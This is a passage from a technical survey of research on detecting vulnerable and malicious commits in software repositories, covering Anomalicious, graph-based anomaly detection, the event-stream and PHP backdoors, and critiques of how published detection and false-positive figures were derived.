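Riom and colleagues could not establish which commits the original test had counted as harmless. The test apparently counted unlabelled commits too, because its curve shows precision falling to almost nothing. Only 468 test commits had labels, 219 as vulnerable and 249 as repairs, and flagging all of them would still give a precision of 47%.

Lomio, Iannone and colleagues, in *Just-in-Time Software Vulnerability Detection* (2022), tested eight learning algorithms on nine Java projects. Basic algorithms rarely did well. Boosting, which trains a series of simple models, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones, could help considerably, but adding more kinds of measurement did not reliably improve the results. The evidence is thin because the sample had only 90 vulnerable commits, 44 of them from one project, Jenkins. To save computing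 time, Lomio and colleagues used 8,991 of the projects' 56,286 commits but kept all the vulnerable ones, which raised the vulnerable share from 0.16% to 1%.

### From a balanced test to a whole repository

A working detector has to judge every commit, and most have nothing to do with security. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier tests often left these ordinary commits out, so detectors only had to tell commits that introduced a vulnerability from commits that fixed one. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight detectors with and without the ordinary commits. They used more than a million commits from the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, and always trained on older commits and tested on newer ones.

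The labels for FFmpeg came from V-SZZ, which finds nothing when a repair deletes no lines. For Linux, the labels could come from the "Fixes:" lines in which kernel developers are supposed to name the faulty commit.

Their main score is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. Unlike the ordinary AUC, it depends on the base rate, and a random ranking scores about the base rate. The table gives averages for detectors trained and tested on the same kinds of commits.

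| Test commits | Share vulnerable | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, security-related only | 35% | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| FFmpeg, all | 2.5% | 0.091 | 0.738 |
| Linux, security-related only | 35% | 0.805 | 0.853 |
| Linux, all | 0.6% | 0.016 | 0.641 |

On Linux, PR-AUC fell by 98%, partly because vulnerable commits were rarer. That alone would have lowered the PR-AUC of a random ranking from about 0.35 to 0.006. But AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable commits are, also fell, so the task itself became harder. Ordinary commits apparently resemble vulnerable ones more than security repairs do.

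A model's score on the easier test was a poor guide to its score on the harder one. JITFine, a neural network that reads the code and message along with Kamei and colleagues' measurements, had the highest PR-AUC on FFmpeg, 0.959, when the test included only security-related commits. When the test included all commits, its PR-AUC was 0.111 on FFmpeg and 0.005 on Linux, where it did no better than chance. SimCom, which averages the predictions of a decision tree and a neural network, had the best PR-AUC on the full histories, but it reached only 0.134 on FFmpeg and 0.031 on Linux. TLEL, which combines many decision trees and uses no code or message text, had the highest AUC on Linux, 0.787.

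A rebuilt VCCFinder scored 0.071 on FFmpeg and 0.013 on Linux, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim of 60% precision at a 24% detection rate. The rebuilt version may even have had an unfair advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues list among its measurements how often later commits changed the same files. This cannot be known when a commit arrives, and Perl and colleagues had kept it out of their detector. Nguyen and colleagues also say that the original test covered only security-related commits, but Perl and colleagues report flagging 89 of all 79,688 commits in their test period.

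Deleting harmless commits from the training data until they were equal in number to the harmful ones, as Kamei and colleagues had done, raised the average PR-AUC on Linux from 0.016 to 0.062. Nearly all of this gain came from three of the seven detectors. DeepJIT improved the most, from 0.005 to 0.160, but its yes-or-no predictions still had an F1 score of only 0.012, about what flagging every commit would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the existing detectors are unlikely to be ready for practical use.

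Errors in the labels make the exact scores uncertain, though Nguyen and colleagues argue that a few mislabelled commits would hardly matter among so many harmless ones. The Linux test has only 922 known vulnerable commits and about 157,000 labelled harmless. If just 0.6% of the latter contain an undiscovered vulnerability, they outnumber the known cases, and a detector that correctly ranks them highly gets a lower score. People have also had less time to find vulnerabilities in newer commits. In FFmpeg, the vulnerable share drops from about 8% of the training commits to 2.5% of the test commits, and vulnerabilities not yet discovered may explain part of the drop.

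### Why the labels contain almost no deliberate harm

SZZ traces a repair to the commit that introduced the defect, but it does not record intent. If someone finds and removes a planted backdoor, the commit that introduced it gets the same label as an accidental bug. If nobody finds it, the commit counts as harmless. The `wait4` change of 2003 would have no label, because it never entered the kernel's master copy and there was no repair to trace.

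Because so few backdoors have been confirmed, defect prediction models are trained almost entirely on ordinary mistakes. These are more common in large commits, changes spread over many files and work by occasional contributors, all of which an attacker can avoid. Kamei and colleagues found that most of the defects their model missed were in changes that touched few files and were not described as bug fixes.

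## Rules over commit metadata to find malicious commits, 2021

In 2021 a team from the Rochester Institute of Technology, Microsoft Research and GitHub used anomaly detection to find malicious commits. Their tool, Anomalicious, uses a repository's history and GitHub's records about it, such as account ages and pull requests. It doesn't analyze what the code does, so it works for any programming language. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote its rules by hand, so it needed no labelled examples for training. A project could also adjust the rules, and a maintainer could see which ones a commit had broken.

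### The five factors

The tool bases its verdict on five factors: the size of the change, sensitive files, file history, pull requests and trust in the author.

It measures a commit's size in seven ways: lines added and removed, files added, removed, modified and renamed, and the number of file types modified. It averages each measurement over the whole repository and for each author, then looks for outliers with the same two-standard-deviation test as UEDashboard. The test has the same weakness here.

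Sensitive files are mainly those that control how a program is built or which outside packages it uses. An attacker can plant a backdoor through them without changing the program's own code. The default list has 15 file extensions, including `.xml`, `.json`, `.jar`, `.dat` and `.exe`.

File history shows how familiar the author is with the files in the commit. The owner of a file is whoever made the largest share of the commits to it. By default, anyone with at least half the owner's share is a majority contributor, so if the owner made 20% of the commits, 10% is enough. The tool also records when an author changes a file for the first time.

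It checks whether the commit belongs to a pull request that was closed without being merged. Seven separate rules assess trust in the author.

### How the tool rates an author

With the settings that Gonzalez and colleagues used, an author breaks a trust rule if:

1. the tool cannot identify their GitHub username;
2. their account is younger than a set number of days;
3. they have made few other commits to the repository;
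4. the commit is their first;
5. they made at least half of their commits on the same day;
6. they made their first commit to the repository within the past seven days;
7. at least half of their pull requests were rejected.

Authors who break at least half of these rules count as untrusted. A newcomer's first commit breaks four of the seven, rules 3 to 6, which makes the newcomer untrusted. But the tool does not flag a commit for this reason alone, because an untrusted author is only one of the seven things it checks for in a commit.

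Rules 2 and 6 measure age on the day the tool runs, not on the day of the commit. If an attacker opened an account in 2018 and made a malicious commit the same week, the account would be two years old in a 2020 test. These rules might therefore help in a live project, but they could help little in experiments on old commits.

### Seven decision rules and one threshold

The tool then applies seven decision rules to the commit itself.

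| Rule | A commit breaks it if |
|---|---|
| R1 | it touches at least one sensitive file |
| R2 | a set share of its files are new to the author |
| R3 | the author is neither owner nor majority contributor for at least 75% of its files |
| R4 | it adds an outlying number of files and touches none that the author owns or contributes to heavily |
| R5 | a set share of its size measurements are outliers |
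| R6 | its author is untrusted |
| R7 | it is linked to a set number of rejected pull requests |

Some rules do not apply to every commit. For example, R2 and R3 skip an author's first commit because there is no earlier work to compare it with. The tool divides the number of broken rules by the total and flags the commit if the result reaches a decision threshold. One of the tool's reports, discussed below, implies that the total includes only the rules that apply, so the number of rules a commit must break to be flagged varies.

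| Rules that apply | Broken rules needed at a threshold of 0.5 | At 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

Every rule has the same weight, so editing one configuration file counts as much as having an untrusted author. R2, R3 and R4 also overlap, since all three concern files that the author has rarely or never worked on. A developer who edits an unfamiliar part of the project can break all three with one commit.

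### The event-stream backdoor

One attack in the tests shows how the rules work together. In 2018 developers downloaded event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, about two million times a week. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) traces how a GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help maintain the package and received the right to publish new versions. At first right9ctrl made harmless commits, such as adding examples and updating the README. Then, on 9 September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream.

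The malicious code was added to flatmap-stream later, in version 0.1.1, released on 5 October. The new entry allowed any compatible later version, so it accepted this one. According to *Details about the event-stream incident*, by the JavaScript package registry npm, the code targeted a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. It used a package description as the key to decrypt itself, so it had no effect in other programs. Inside Copay, it stole the keys to accounts that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's security team learned of the attack on 26 November, 78 days after the commit.

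A detector that read only the code in the September commit would have found nothing malicious. Anomalicious flagged the commit, and Gonzalez and colleagues reproduce its report. The commit changed two sensitive files: `package.json`, which lists the packages event-stream needs, and `package-lock.json`, which records their exact versions. It was also larger than usual for its author.

| Measurement | This commit | Author's average |
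|---|---|---|
| Files in the commit | 4 | 1.69 |
| Files modified | 3 | 1.31 |
| File types | 3 | 1.19 |

The report rates the author as trusted and gives the share of broken rules as 33.33%. The commit broke two rules, R1 and R5, so the tool must have counted only six of its seven rules. The commit only just reached the test's threshold of 0.33. If all seven rules had applied, the share would have been 28.57% and the tool would have missed the commit.

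It would also have missed the attack at the threshold of 0.5 that Gonzalez and colleagues used for healthy repositories, where a commit must break at least three of the six rules to be flagged. The commit would have broken only one rule under those settings, because they require half of the size measurements to be outliers and only three of the seven (43%) were.

Even a flag raised on the day of the commit might not have stopped the attack. A maintainer who investigated would have found no malicious code in flatmap-stream, because the harmful version came out 26 days later. Right9ctrl, who had become a maintainer, might also have been the one reading the report. The tool flagged ten other commits in the repository, which all reorganised code or added packages, so this one would not have stood out. The original owner could still have asked why a new maintainer was adding an unfamiliar package.

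### What the tool flagged in 100 npm packages

Gonzalez and colleagues ran the tool on 100 repositories of npm packages with no known malicious commits to see how often it flags commits in ordinary projects. Each repository had at least 100 commits; the median was 418 and the maximum was 18,603. The tool flagged less than 1% of commits in 56 repositories, less than 2% in 86 and less than 5% in 99.

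Flagging 1% of commits produces about four flags over the life of a repository with the median number of commits. The trimmed-down version of Treude and colleagues' tool flagged 15% of commits.

But Gonzalez and colleagues chose the settings on the same 100 repositories. They tried eight combinations and kept the one that flagged the fewest commits. The repositories contained no known attacks, so this procedure did not test whether a combination could catch one, and a combination that flagged no commits would have ranked first.

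They then examined the flagged commits in Angular.js, a framework for building web applications. The tool had flagged 34 of the project's 8,978 commits, or 0.38%. Most changed the project's build tools, documentation or outside packages, and only five touched the framework's own source code. Ten of the flagged commits added or updated individual packages. Others switched development tools, updated the licence or deleted obsolete settings files. The tool also flagged the repository's first commit because it added so many files.

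| What triggered a rule | Flagged commits, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Author changed files for the first time | 29 |
| Sensitive files | 26 |
| Many outlying size measurements | 20 |
| Mostly files that the author had contributed little to | 16 |
| Many new files, and none of the author's usual ones | 12 |
| Untrusted author | 2 |

So the typical flagged commit was a change to the build system by a trusted developer who rarely worked on it. Gonzalez and colleagues believe a maintainer would want to know about such commits, but they did not ask any maintainers. They also found that the tool's reports revealed too little about a commit's purpose for a maintainer to decide whether to act.

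The GitHub pages for half of the flagged commits referred to a merged pull request or an issue, which suggested that other people had discussed the change. The tool counts only evidence against a commit, so Gonzalez and colleagues propose counting signs of review in the commit's favour. A merge recorded by GitHub would be better evidence of review than a reference in the commit message, because the submitter writes the message.

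### Fifteen infected repositories

To measure detection, Gonzalez and colleagues found 15 repositories whose malicious commits were still on GitHub. One was event-stream. Another was minimap, a code-preview package for the Atom text editor. An employee of the company Kite had added advertising pop-ups to minimap.

One family of malware had infected all of the other 13. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* describes how the malware searches a developer's computer for projects made with NetBeans, a program for writing Java. It copies its payload into each project as `cache.dat` and edits `build-impl.xml` so that the payload runs whenever someone builds the project. The developer then commits the altered files. GitHub found 26 infected projects, whose owners did not know they were publishing malware.

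In these cases, developers with no malicious intent committed malware from their own accounts, following their usual working habits. A valid signature would prove only that the account's owner had committed it.

For this test, Gonzalez and colleagues lowered the decision threshold to 0.33. The tool found the malicious commit in eight of the 15 repositories, the 53.33% reported in the paper's abstract. They do not give a precision, but it can be calculated from their results for each repository.

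| Repositories | Commits | Flagged | Malicious commits found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimap | 1,662 | 72 | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| event-stream | 291 | 11 | 1 of 1 | 9% |
| 13 with Octopus Scanner | 394 | 31 | 7 of 13 | 23% |
| All 15 | 2,347 | 114 | 8 of 15 | 7% |

A maintainer would have to read about 14 flagged commits to find each malicious one. But the tool found eight malicious commits, while picking the same number of commits at random in each repository would have found one or two on average.

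The false-positive rate was about 4.5%, or 106 of 2,332 harmless commits. If only 1 commit in 10,000 were malicious, precision would be roughly 0.1%, or about 850 flags for each malicious commit found. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports that administrators of package registries want scanners with false-positive rates below 0.01%. That requirement concerns whole packages rather than commits, but it suggests how many false alarms reviewers will tolerate. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and an average detection rate of 90% for Lily, a newer tool that looks for backdoors in the code itself, though it was tested on different commits.

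Some of the 106 false positives would still have interested a maintainer. At least three removed the malware. In a Pac-Man project, Gonzalez and colleagues also found a commit whose author claimed in the message to have deleted a `.jar` file (a packaged Java program) and rebuilt others. The author had actually renamed two of the files from "Pacman" to "Piacman" and deleted none. The tool flagged the commit because the author had never touched those sensitive files before. It does not compare messages with changes, and the researchers noticed the mismatch when they read the commit.

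### How far the result generalises

The detection rate is based on 15 cases. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 75%. They are far from independent, because 13 involve the same malware making the same changes to the same two files.

The rules were also designed partly in response to this malware. Gonzalez and colleagues say that Octopus Scanner first prompted them to include sensitive files as a factor, and both `.dat` and `.xml` are on their list. They found the infected repositories by searching GitHub for `cache.dat`, so each of the 13 malicious commits could be expected to break R1. The rules found seven of the 13 commits that this simple search had already found.

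Gonzalez and colleagues argue that such searches only find known malware, whereas metadata can reveal attacks nobody has seen before. In their test, the evidence for this comes from two projects. The tool narrowly caught the attack on event-stream, but on minimap it flagged 72 harmless commits and missed the malicious one.

### Two headline figures from two settings

Gonzalez and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool found 53.33% of malicious commits "while flagging less than 1% of commits for most repositories". The two figures come from different repositories and different settings, although the sentence reads as if they were one result.

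| | 100 npm repositories | 15 infected repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Share of size measurements that must be outliers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Majority-contributor threshold | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Basis for choosing the settings | Fewest flags | Balance between attacks found and flags raised |
| Commits flagged | Under 1% in 56 repositories | 4.9% overall |
| Malicious commits found | None known to be present | 8 of 15 |

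In four of the infected repositories, the tool flagged no commits and so missed the attack. It flagged at least 1% of commits in each of the others, and at least 3% wherever it found the malicious commit.

The paper's conclusion reports the two experiments separately, but later readers have combined them. Vu and colleagues write that the method finds 53.3% of malicious commits while flagging under 1% of commits "in the studied dataset". The stricter settings would have missed event-stream, but the experiments do not show how many of the other 14 of the 15 attacks they would have caught. The experiments also do not show how many flags the looser settings would have raised in the npm repositories.

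In both experiments, Gonzalez and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same data they reported results for. A fairer test would fix the settings before applying them to new repositories. Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the rules for *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* and tried them on 19 repositories. The rules found five backdoors but missed the one in event-stream.

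### What the seven missed commits had in common

All seven missed commits came from authors the tool rated as trusted. So did six of the eight commits it found, so the trust rule contributed to only two detections. One of those two was its author's first commit, and the other came from an author who had made just two commits, both on the same day.

All eight detected commits touched sensitive files, but so did six of the seven missed ones. The missed commits broke too few other rules to be flagged. Six consisted mostly of new files, but the number of new files was normal for their authors. In the seventh, the author already owned most of the files. Two of the seven had some outlying size measurements, but fewer than the required 40%.

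The small size of the repositories partly explains the misses. Half of the repositories had 12 commits or fewer, and four of the misses came from repositories with only four or five. Gonzalez and colleagues set a minimum of five commits because they found that five was enough for the outlier test, but their table includes a repository with four.

Five commits are too few for a test based on two standard deviations. Suppose that four commits add one file each and the fifth adds 1,000. The mean is 200.8 files and the standard deviation is 399.6, so the fifth commit is exactly two standard deviations above the mean. Adding more files would not move it further away, because that would raise both the mean and the standard deviation. If the other four commits differ at all, the fifth is less than two standard deviations above the mean. With four commits, the limit is 1.73. The tool therefore had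 almost no chance of finding an outlier in repositories this small, which left R4 and R5 with almost nothing to detect.

In seven of the 15 repositories, the malicious commit was also the first in the history. Someone had copied an existing project, the malware had infected the copy, and the copy then became a new repository. The tool had no earlier commits to compare with the malicious one, and its measures of ownership were meaningless or misleading.

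Longer histories would solve these problems, but malicious commits from established authors would still be hard to detect. A developer's past commits help a malicious one look normal, whether an attacker has stolen the account, malware has infected the computer or the developer has bad intentions. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the tool needs further factors to catch malicious commits by a project's main contributors. They also warn against relying on trust alone, because attackers often hijack existing accounts.

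### Why so few malicious commits are available

Gonzalez and colleagues call the lack of known malicious commits the main obstacle to better detectors. When a project discovers malware in its repository, it usually deletes the repository or removes the commit from its history to avoid scaring off users. This protects anyone who might download the code, but it destroys evidence that researchers need. Gonzalez and colleagues ask readers to send in any other examples they know of on Twitter.

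The surviving examples are probably not typical. Many of the infected repositories look like small personal projects, whose owners may never have noticed the malware. Maintainers of popular projects are more likely to find a backdoor and remove it from the commit history, so the data may be missing attacks on the repositories that most need protection.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on a meeting of industry security specialists, describes detecting malicious commits as a mix of human judgment and imperfect heuristics. Participants still found it very hard to infer intent from a single commit.

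Examples of malicious packages are much easier to get than examples of malicious commits. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) counts more than 10,000 vetted examples from npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, in two public collections. But their labels apply to whole packages or versions and do not identify the commit that introduced the harmful code. For event-stream, such a label would mark version 3.3.6, although the code that stole the Bitcoin keys was never in event-stream's own repository.

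## Learned models of normal development, 2023 to 2025

The rules in Anomalicious cover only the warning signs that their designers thought of. Ganz and colleagues at the software company SAP, Bielefeld University and the Technical University of Berlin tried to detect malicious commits without such a list. They trained a neural network on the histories of ordinary projects and flagged commits that did not fit what it had learned. They tested the network on real backdoors. Other researchers used simpler statistics to look for anomalous commits of any kind, which raised the question of how to tell whether a flag was correct.

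### A "typo fix" at six in the morning

On 28 March 2021 someone pushed two malicious commits to the repository of PHP, a programming language used to run many websites. According to *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026), the attacker used stolen credentials and attributed the first commit to Rasmus Lerdorf and the second to Nikita Popov, both PHP maintainers. Other maintainers noticed the commits before the code reached a release.

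The first commit was disguised as a typo fix. Its code checked for the word "zerodium" in a header that browsers send with each request, and ran whatever followed the word. Anyone who knew the word could have run their own code on a server that used this version of PHP.

Ganz and colleagues argue that a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws would not have flagged the commit, but that the commit history contained clues. The commit arrived at about 06:00, although the impersonated developer's previous 20 had all come after 18:00. It also changed more than a typo fix should. The attack continued in a second commit, and a detector that examines commits one at a time would not connect the two.

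The hour of a commit is unreliable evidence, because whoever submits a commit can set its timestamps. An attacker who had looked at the maintainer's habits could have dated the commit to the evening.

### The collaboration graph

Ganz and colleagues keep such connections by turning a repository's history into a graph, a network of nodes joined by links. Their graphs for 109 repositories contain over 100,000 commits and more than a million nodes.

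| Node | Links to | Examples of recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Their commits | Number of commits and projects, account age, name, email address |
| Commit | The next commit, and the files and methods it changes | Message, time, whether it is a merge, effect on maintainability |
| File | The methods it contains | Name, type, length, number of methods |
| Method | | Name, name of its file |
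| Branch | Its commits | Name |

The links also have attributes. The link from a commit to a file records whether the commit created, modified or deleted the file, and the link from a file to a method records the method's length and complexity. In *Can You Trust the Commit?*, a talk comparing this detector with Anomalicious, Shree points out that some of these measurements come from the code, which Anomalicious does not read.

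A neural network needs numbers, so Ganz and colleagues convert everything else. They turn each message into 100 numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. They also count how many single-character edits separate a developer's name from their email address, which might expose a fake address. For the time of day they use

time = ½ × (1 − cos(2π × hour / 24))

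This value is 0 at midnight, rises to 1 at noon and falls again, so the morning mirrors the afternoon. The feature cannot separate 06:00 from 18:00, which both get 0.5, and this is close to the contrast in the PHP example. Adding the sine of the same angle would have solved the problem. Even without it, a developer who works late in the evening would look different from one who works at dawn, since a commit at 21:00 gets 0.15.

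### From the graph to a score

The method has two training stages, after which it can score any node.

1. **Compression.** A graph neural network describes each node with a list of numbers. In each layer, a node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them and updates its own list, so that a commit's numbers come to reflect its surroundings as well as its own attributes. The network is part of an autoencoder, which compresses the lists and then tries to rebuild the original attributes from the compressed version. It can only do this well if it picks up regularities in how people develop software. The autoencoder is "variational", meaning that it compresses each node to a small bell curve instead of a single point.
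2. **One-class learning.** Ganz and colleagues then discard the half that rebuilds the attributes. They take the average of the compressed nodes as a centre, c, and train the remaining half to place normal nodes close to it. This is called one-class learning because the training data consists mostly of a single class, normal activity.

A node's anomaly score is its distance from c, and the detector flags a commit when this distance exceeds one standard deviation.

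The second stage uses a few labelled anomalies to guide training. Each unlabelled node adds its distance from the centre to the total error, while each labelled anomaly adds 0.75 divided by its distance. An anomaly at distance 0.5 adds 1.5, and one at distance 4 adds 0.19. Training reduces the total by moving unlabelled nodes towards the centre and labelled anomalies away from it.

Ganz and colleagues train one model on many repositories, so it can judge even a project's very first commit.

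### Five invented anomalies

Ganz and colleagues used artificial labelled anomalies because real backdoors are scarce and they wanted to save those for the test. They inserted five kinds of forgery into 90 of the 100 repositories that Gonzalez and colleagues had used. The other ten were no longer available.

| Type | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Copy a commit to the end of the history and link it to random developers |
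| Topology | Copy a commit and replace its attributes with those of randomly chosen commits |
| Time | Copy a commit and give it another commit's time |
| Message | Copy a commit and give it another commit's message |
| Numerical features | Replace a node's attributes with those of the most different node of the same type |

On this calibration data the model had an AUC of 0.86. It detected 88% of the forgeries but also flagged 22% of the normal items. Ganz and colleagues say the authorship and numerical forgeries were probably too easy. The model did worst on swapped messages, with 65% accuracy, so it was not good at noticing mismatches between a message and a change, like the one in PHP's typo fix.

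The forgeries also reintroduce some of the designers' assumptions. They simulate someone who uses another person's name, falsifies a time or hides a change behind the wrong message, but not a maintainer who adds harmful code under their own name, at their usual hour, to a file they have edited for years.

### Fifteen of 19 backdoors

The test set had 19 repositories, each with at least one real malicious commit. Eleven contained Octopus Scanner, malware that infects Java projects. The others were PHP, event-stream, minimap, The Great Suspender (a browser extension), node-ipc and colors.js (JavaScript packages), and two Gentoo Linux repositories that attackers compromised in 2018.

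The model found the backdoor in 15 repositories, or 78.9%. The Anomalicious rules, which Ganz and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison, found five, and the method of Goyal and colleagues found three. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data, found 13 using the same attributes as the model but ignoring the links in the graph. As Shree warns, the 78.9% is not comparable with the 53.33% that Gonzalez and colleagues reported, because the repositories differ.

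Sorting the results by the size of the repository changes the picture considerably.

| Repositories | Graph model | Anomalicious rules | Goyal's method | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with more than 100 commits | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 with 91 commits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 with 5 to 35 commits | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 with a single commit | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Six of the 15 hits come from repositories with only one commit. These repositories contain no harmless commits, so a program that flagged everything would find all six backdoors with no false positives. The SVM more or less did this, since it labelled every commit in the 11 smallest repositories as anomalous. Goyal's tool cannot judge a first commit, so it could not have detected these six backdoors.

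The results don't show whether the graph model flagged these commits for their malware or because a one-commit repository looks nothing like its training data, where the shortest history had 123 commits. In the five repositories with 5 to 35 commits, it flagged about half of the harmless commits, although in two of those repositories it found the malware with no false alarms.

The top row matters most for a working project. In that row, the graph model found three of seven backdoors, more than any other method, but with only seven cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. One of the SVM's two detections is uninformative because the SVM flagged every commit in event-stream. Goyal's method found the backdoor in minimap, which the graph model missed. It flagged that commit for changing a JavaScript file together with a style sheet, a rare combination in the project, but it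 also flagged about 15% of minimap's harmless commits.

Ganz and colleagues also tested how well the model would work against an attacker who tries to blend in. They deleted random nodes from the graphs, up to nearly all of the non-commit nodes, and measured the AUC over all node types. Averaged over the different amounts of deletion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 in seven of the eight largest repositories. In the 11 small ones it was between 0.31 and 0.65, which supports the suspicion that the model had learned little about them. However, random deletion only roughly simulates an attack, because someone planning a backdoor can't remove other people's files from the history but can spend months adding harmless commits of their own.

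### Who planted the four that it missed

All four misses are in the top row of the table: minimap, The Great Suspender, node-ipc and colors.js. Ganz and colleagues attribute the first two to the projects' maintainers, which they think is why the model did not flag the author as suspicious. They don't say who was responsible for the other two. In 2022, Marak Squires, who created colors.js, added an endless loop that broke programs using it, and Brandon Nozaki Miller, who maintained node-ipc, added code that overwrote files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses.

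All four backdoors therefore came from people who were entitled to change the code. The model may detect intruders but miss insiders, and results from the larger repositories partly support this. It detected the intrusions at PHP and in both Gentoo repositories. In one of the Gentoo commits, a first-time contributor changed a rarely touched file so that it would delete the home directory of any developer who ran it.

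But event-stream doesn't fit, since its attacker was a maintainer with publishing rights and the model flagged the commit anyway, mainly because it changed `package.json`. The Octopus Scanner infections don't fit either, because the projects' developers unknowingly committed the malware from their own accounts. Those 11 hits are weak evidence, given the size of the repositories.

A long record in the project may matter more than permission to change it. The event-stream attacker had only recently arrived, while Squires and Miller were working on packages they had largely written themselves. The Great Suspender doesn't fit this explanation well either, since its original developer had handed it over to a new owner in 2020. The larger repositories had only five insiders, four missed and one caught, which is too few to settle which explanation is right.

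### Recounting the false alarms

Ganz and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 10.75% when every repository has equal weight, and 0.70% for an average they describe as weighted by the number of commits. They quote the second figure in their introduction. It corresponds to 47 false alarms among the 6,656 commits.

The published rates for individual repositories give a different total. In the larger Gentoo repository, the model flagged 3.23% of 1,284 commits, or about 41. PHP adds about 32, so these two repositories alone exceed the total of 47. Multiplying each repository's rate by its number of commits and adding the results for all 19 gives roughly 156 false alarms, or 2.3%.

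| Method | Average over repositories | Published average over commits | Recalculated average over commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 10.75% | 0.70% | 2.3% |
| Anomalicious rules | 9.77% | 3.96% | 7.8% |
| Goyal's method | 6.68% | 6.97% | 8.8% |
| One-class SVM | 37.95% | 24.57% | 35.6% |

The individual rates reproduce the average over repositories for all four methods, so they are probably not misprints, but they don't reproduce the average over commits for any method. This recalculation does not prove an error, because Ganz and colleagues ran each experiment 16 times and may have used a weighting they don't describe. However, readers can't derive the figure in the introduction from the published table.

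The graph model still has the lowest rate per commit after the correction. But its average over repositories is misleadingly low, because it counts the six single-commit repositories as 0%. Excluding them raises the average from 10.75% to 15.7%.

A team would notice the difference between the two rates. The model flagged about one harmless commit a day in the PHP sample, which covers one month, as well as the two malicious ones. It flagged about eight harmless commits a day in the Gentoo sample, which is larger but covers only five days.

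### When flagging is worth the cost

Ganz and colleagues also ask when a project should use a detector at all. Let r be the cost of reviewing one commit and d the damage from a malicious commit that gets through. With TP true flags, FP false flags, FN missed malicious commits and TN harmless commits left alone, the three options cost:

- review only flagged commits: r × (TP + FP) + d × FN
- never review: d × (TP + FN)
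- review everything: r × (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Subtracting d × FN from the first two lines shows that flagging beats never reviewing when r × (TP + FP) is less than d × TP, or

r / d < TP / (TP + FP)

The right-hand side is the precision. Similarly, flagging is better than reviewing everything when r / d is greater than FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged commits that are malicious, which was about 0.06% in this test.

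In the paper's example, a review takes two hours of a developer's time at $25 an hour, and an undetected backdoor costs $1,400, the average cited for a data breach in the United Kingdom. Flagging therefore saves money if precision is above 50 / 1,400, or 3.57%. With 47 false alarms, precision is 24%, well above that threshold. With 156, precision falls to 15 / 171, or about 9%. Flagging is still the better choice, but a review could take only about five hours before it cost more than it saved, down from about thirteen and a half.

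The test set's base rate weakens the example more than the recalculated false-positive rate does. The set had 19 backdoors in 6,656 commits, about 1 in 350. If 1 commit in 10,000 were malicious, the same detection rate and the recalculated false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.3%, far below 3.57%. Even the published false-positive rate would give only 1.1%. At the prices in the example, a project would then save money by reviewing no commits.

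Few people would accept that advice. The problem is probably the $1,400 figure, since a backdoor in PHP could have cost its users far more. At the lower base rate, flagging pays for itself once an undetected backdoor costs more than about $15,000, which seems likely for widely used software but not for a student project.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer recognises every malicious commit that the detector flags. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners, notes that they usually look for malicious commits through human review because they lack a reliable automated method. Even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the event-stream commit.

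### Outliers without labels

Two other teams used no labelled anomalies and instead looked for statistically unusual commits. Without labels, a detector is easier to build but harder to test.

*DIP-ECOD* (Yang, Miller and Martinez-del-Rincon, 2024) builds on ECOD, a method that measures how far out in the tail of the data each value lies and gives rarer values higher scores. Suppose that only 1% of a developer's commits come as early in the day as a new one, and only 5% have as few deleted lines. ECOD takes the negative logarithm of each share, −ln(0.01) = 4.6 and −ln(0.05) = 3.0, and adds them to get a score of 7.6.

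This fails when unusual values lie in the middle. A developer who works from 9 to 12 and again from 20 to 23 rarely commits at 16:00, but 16:00 is in neither tail. Dip-ECOD first applies the dip test, which measures how far the data departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. If there are several peaks, it cuts the data halfway between them and looks for tails within each part. On nine public datasets, none of them about commits, its average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for ECOD.

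Yang and colleagues then applied it to the most active developer in a company's private repository, using each commit's date and time, number of added and deleted lines, and number of changed files. The developer had made 743 or 738 commits (the paper gives both counts), and they flagged the most anomalous 1%, or seven commits. An engineer reviewed the seven and confirmed three as anomalies that the company had not noticed. Nobody claimed that the three were malicious. The engineer did not review a sample of unflagged commits, so the share of all anomalies that were caught is unknown.

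The commit with the highest score added 29 lines at 3:11 in the morning, although the developer normally worked from nine to five. It dates from August 2017, but Yang and colleagues say their data starts in January 2018. The year is one of the measurements, so the oldest commits may get a higher score just for being old.

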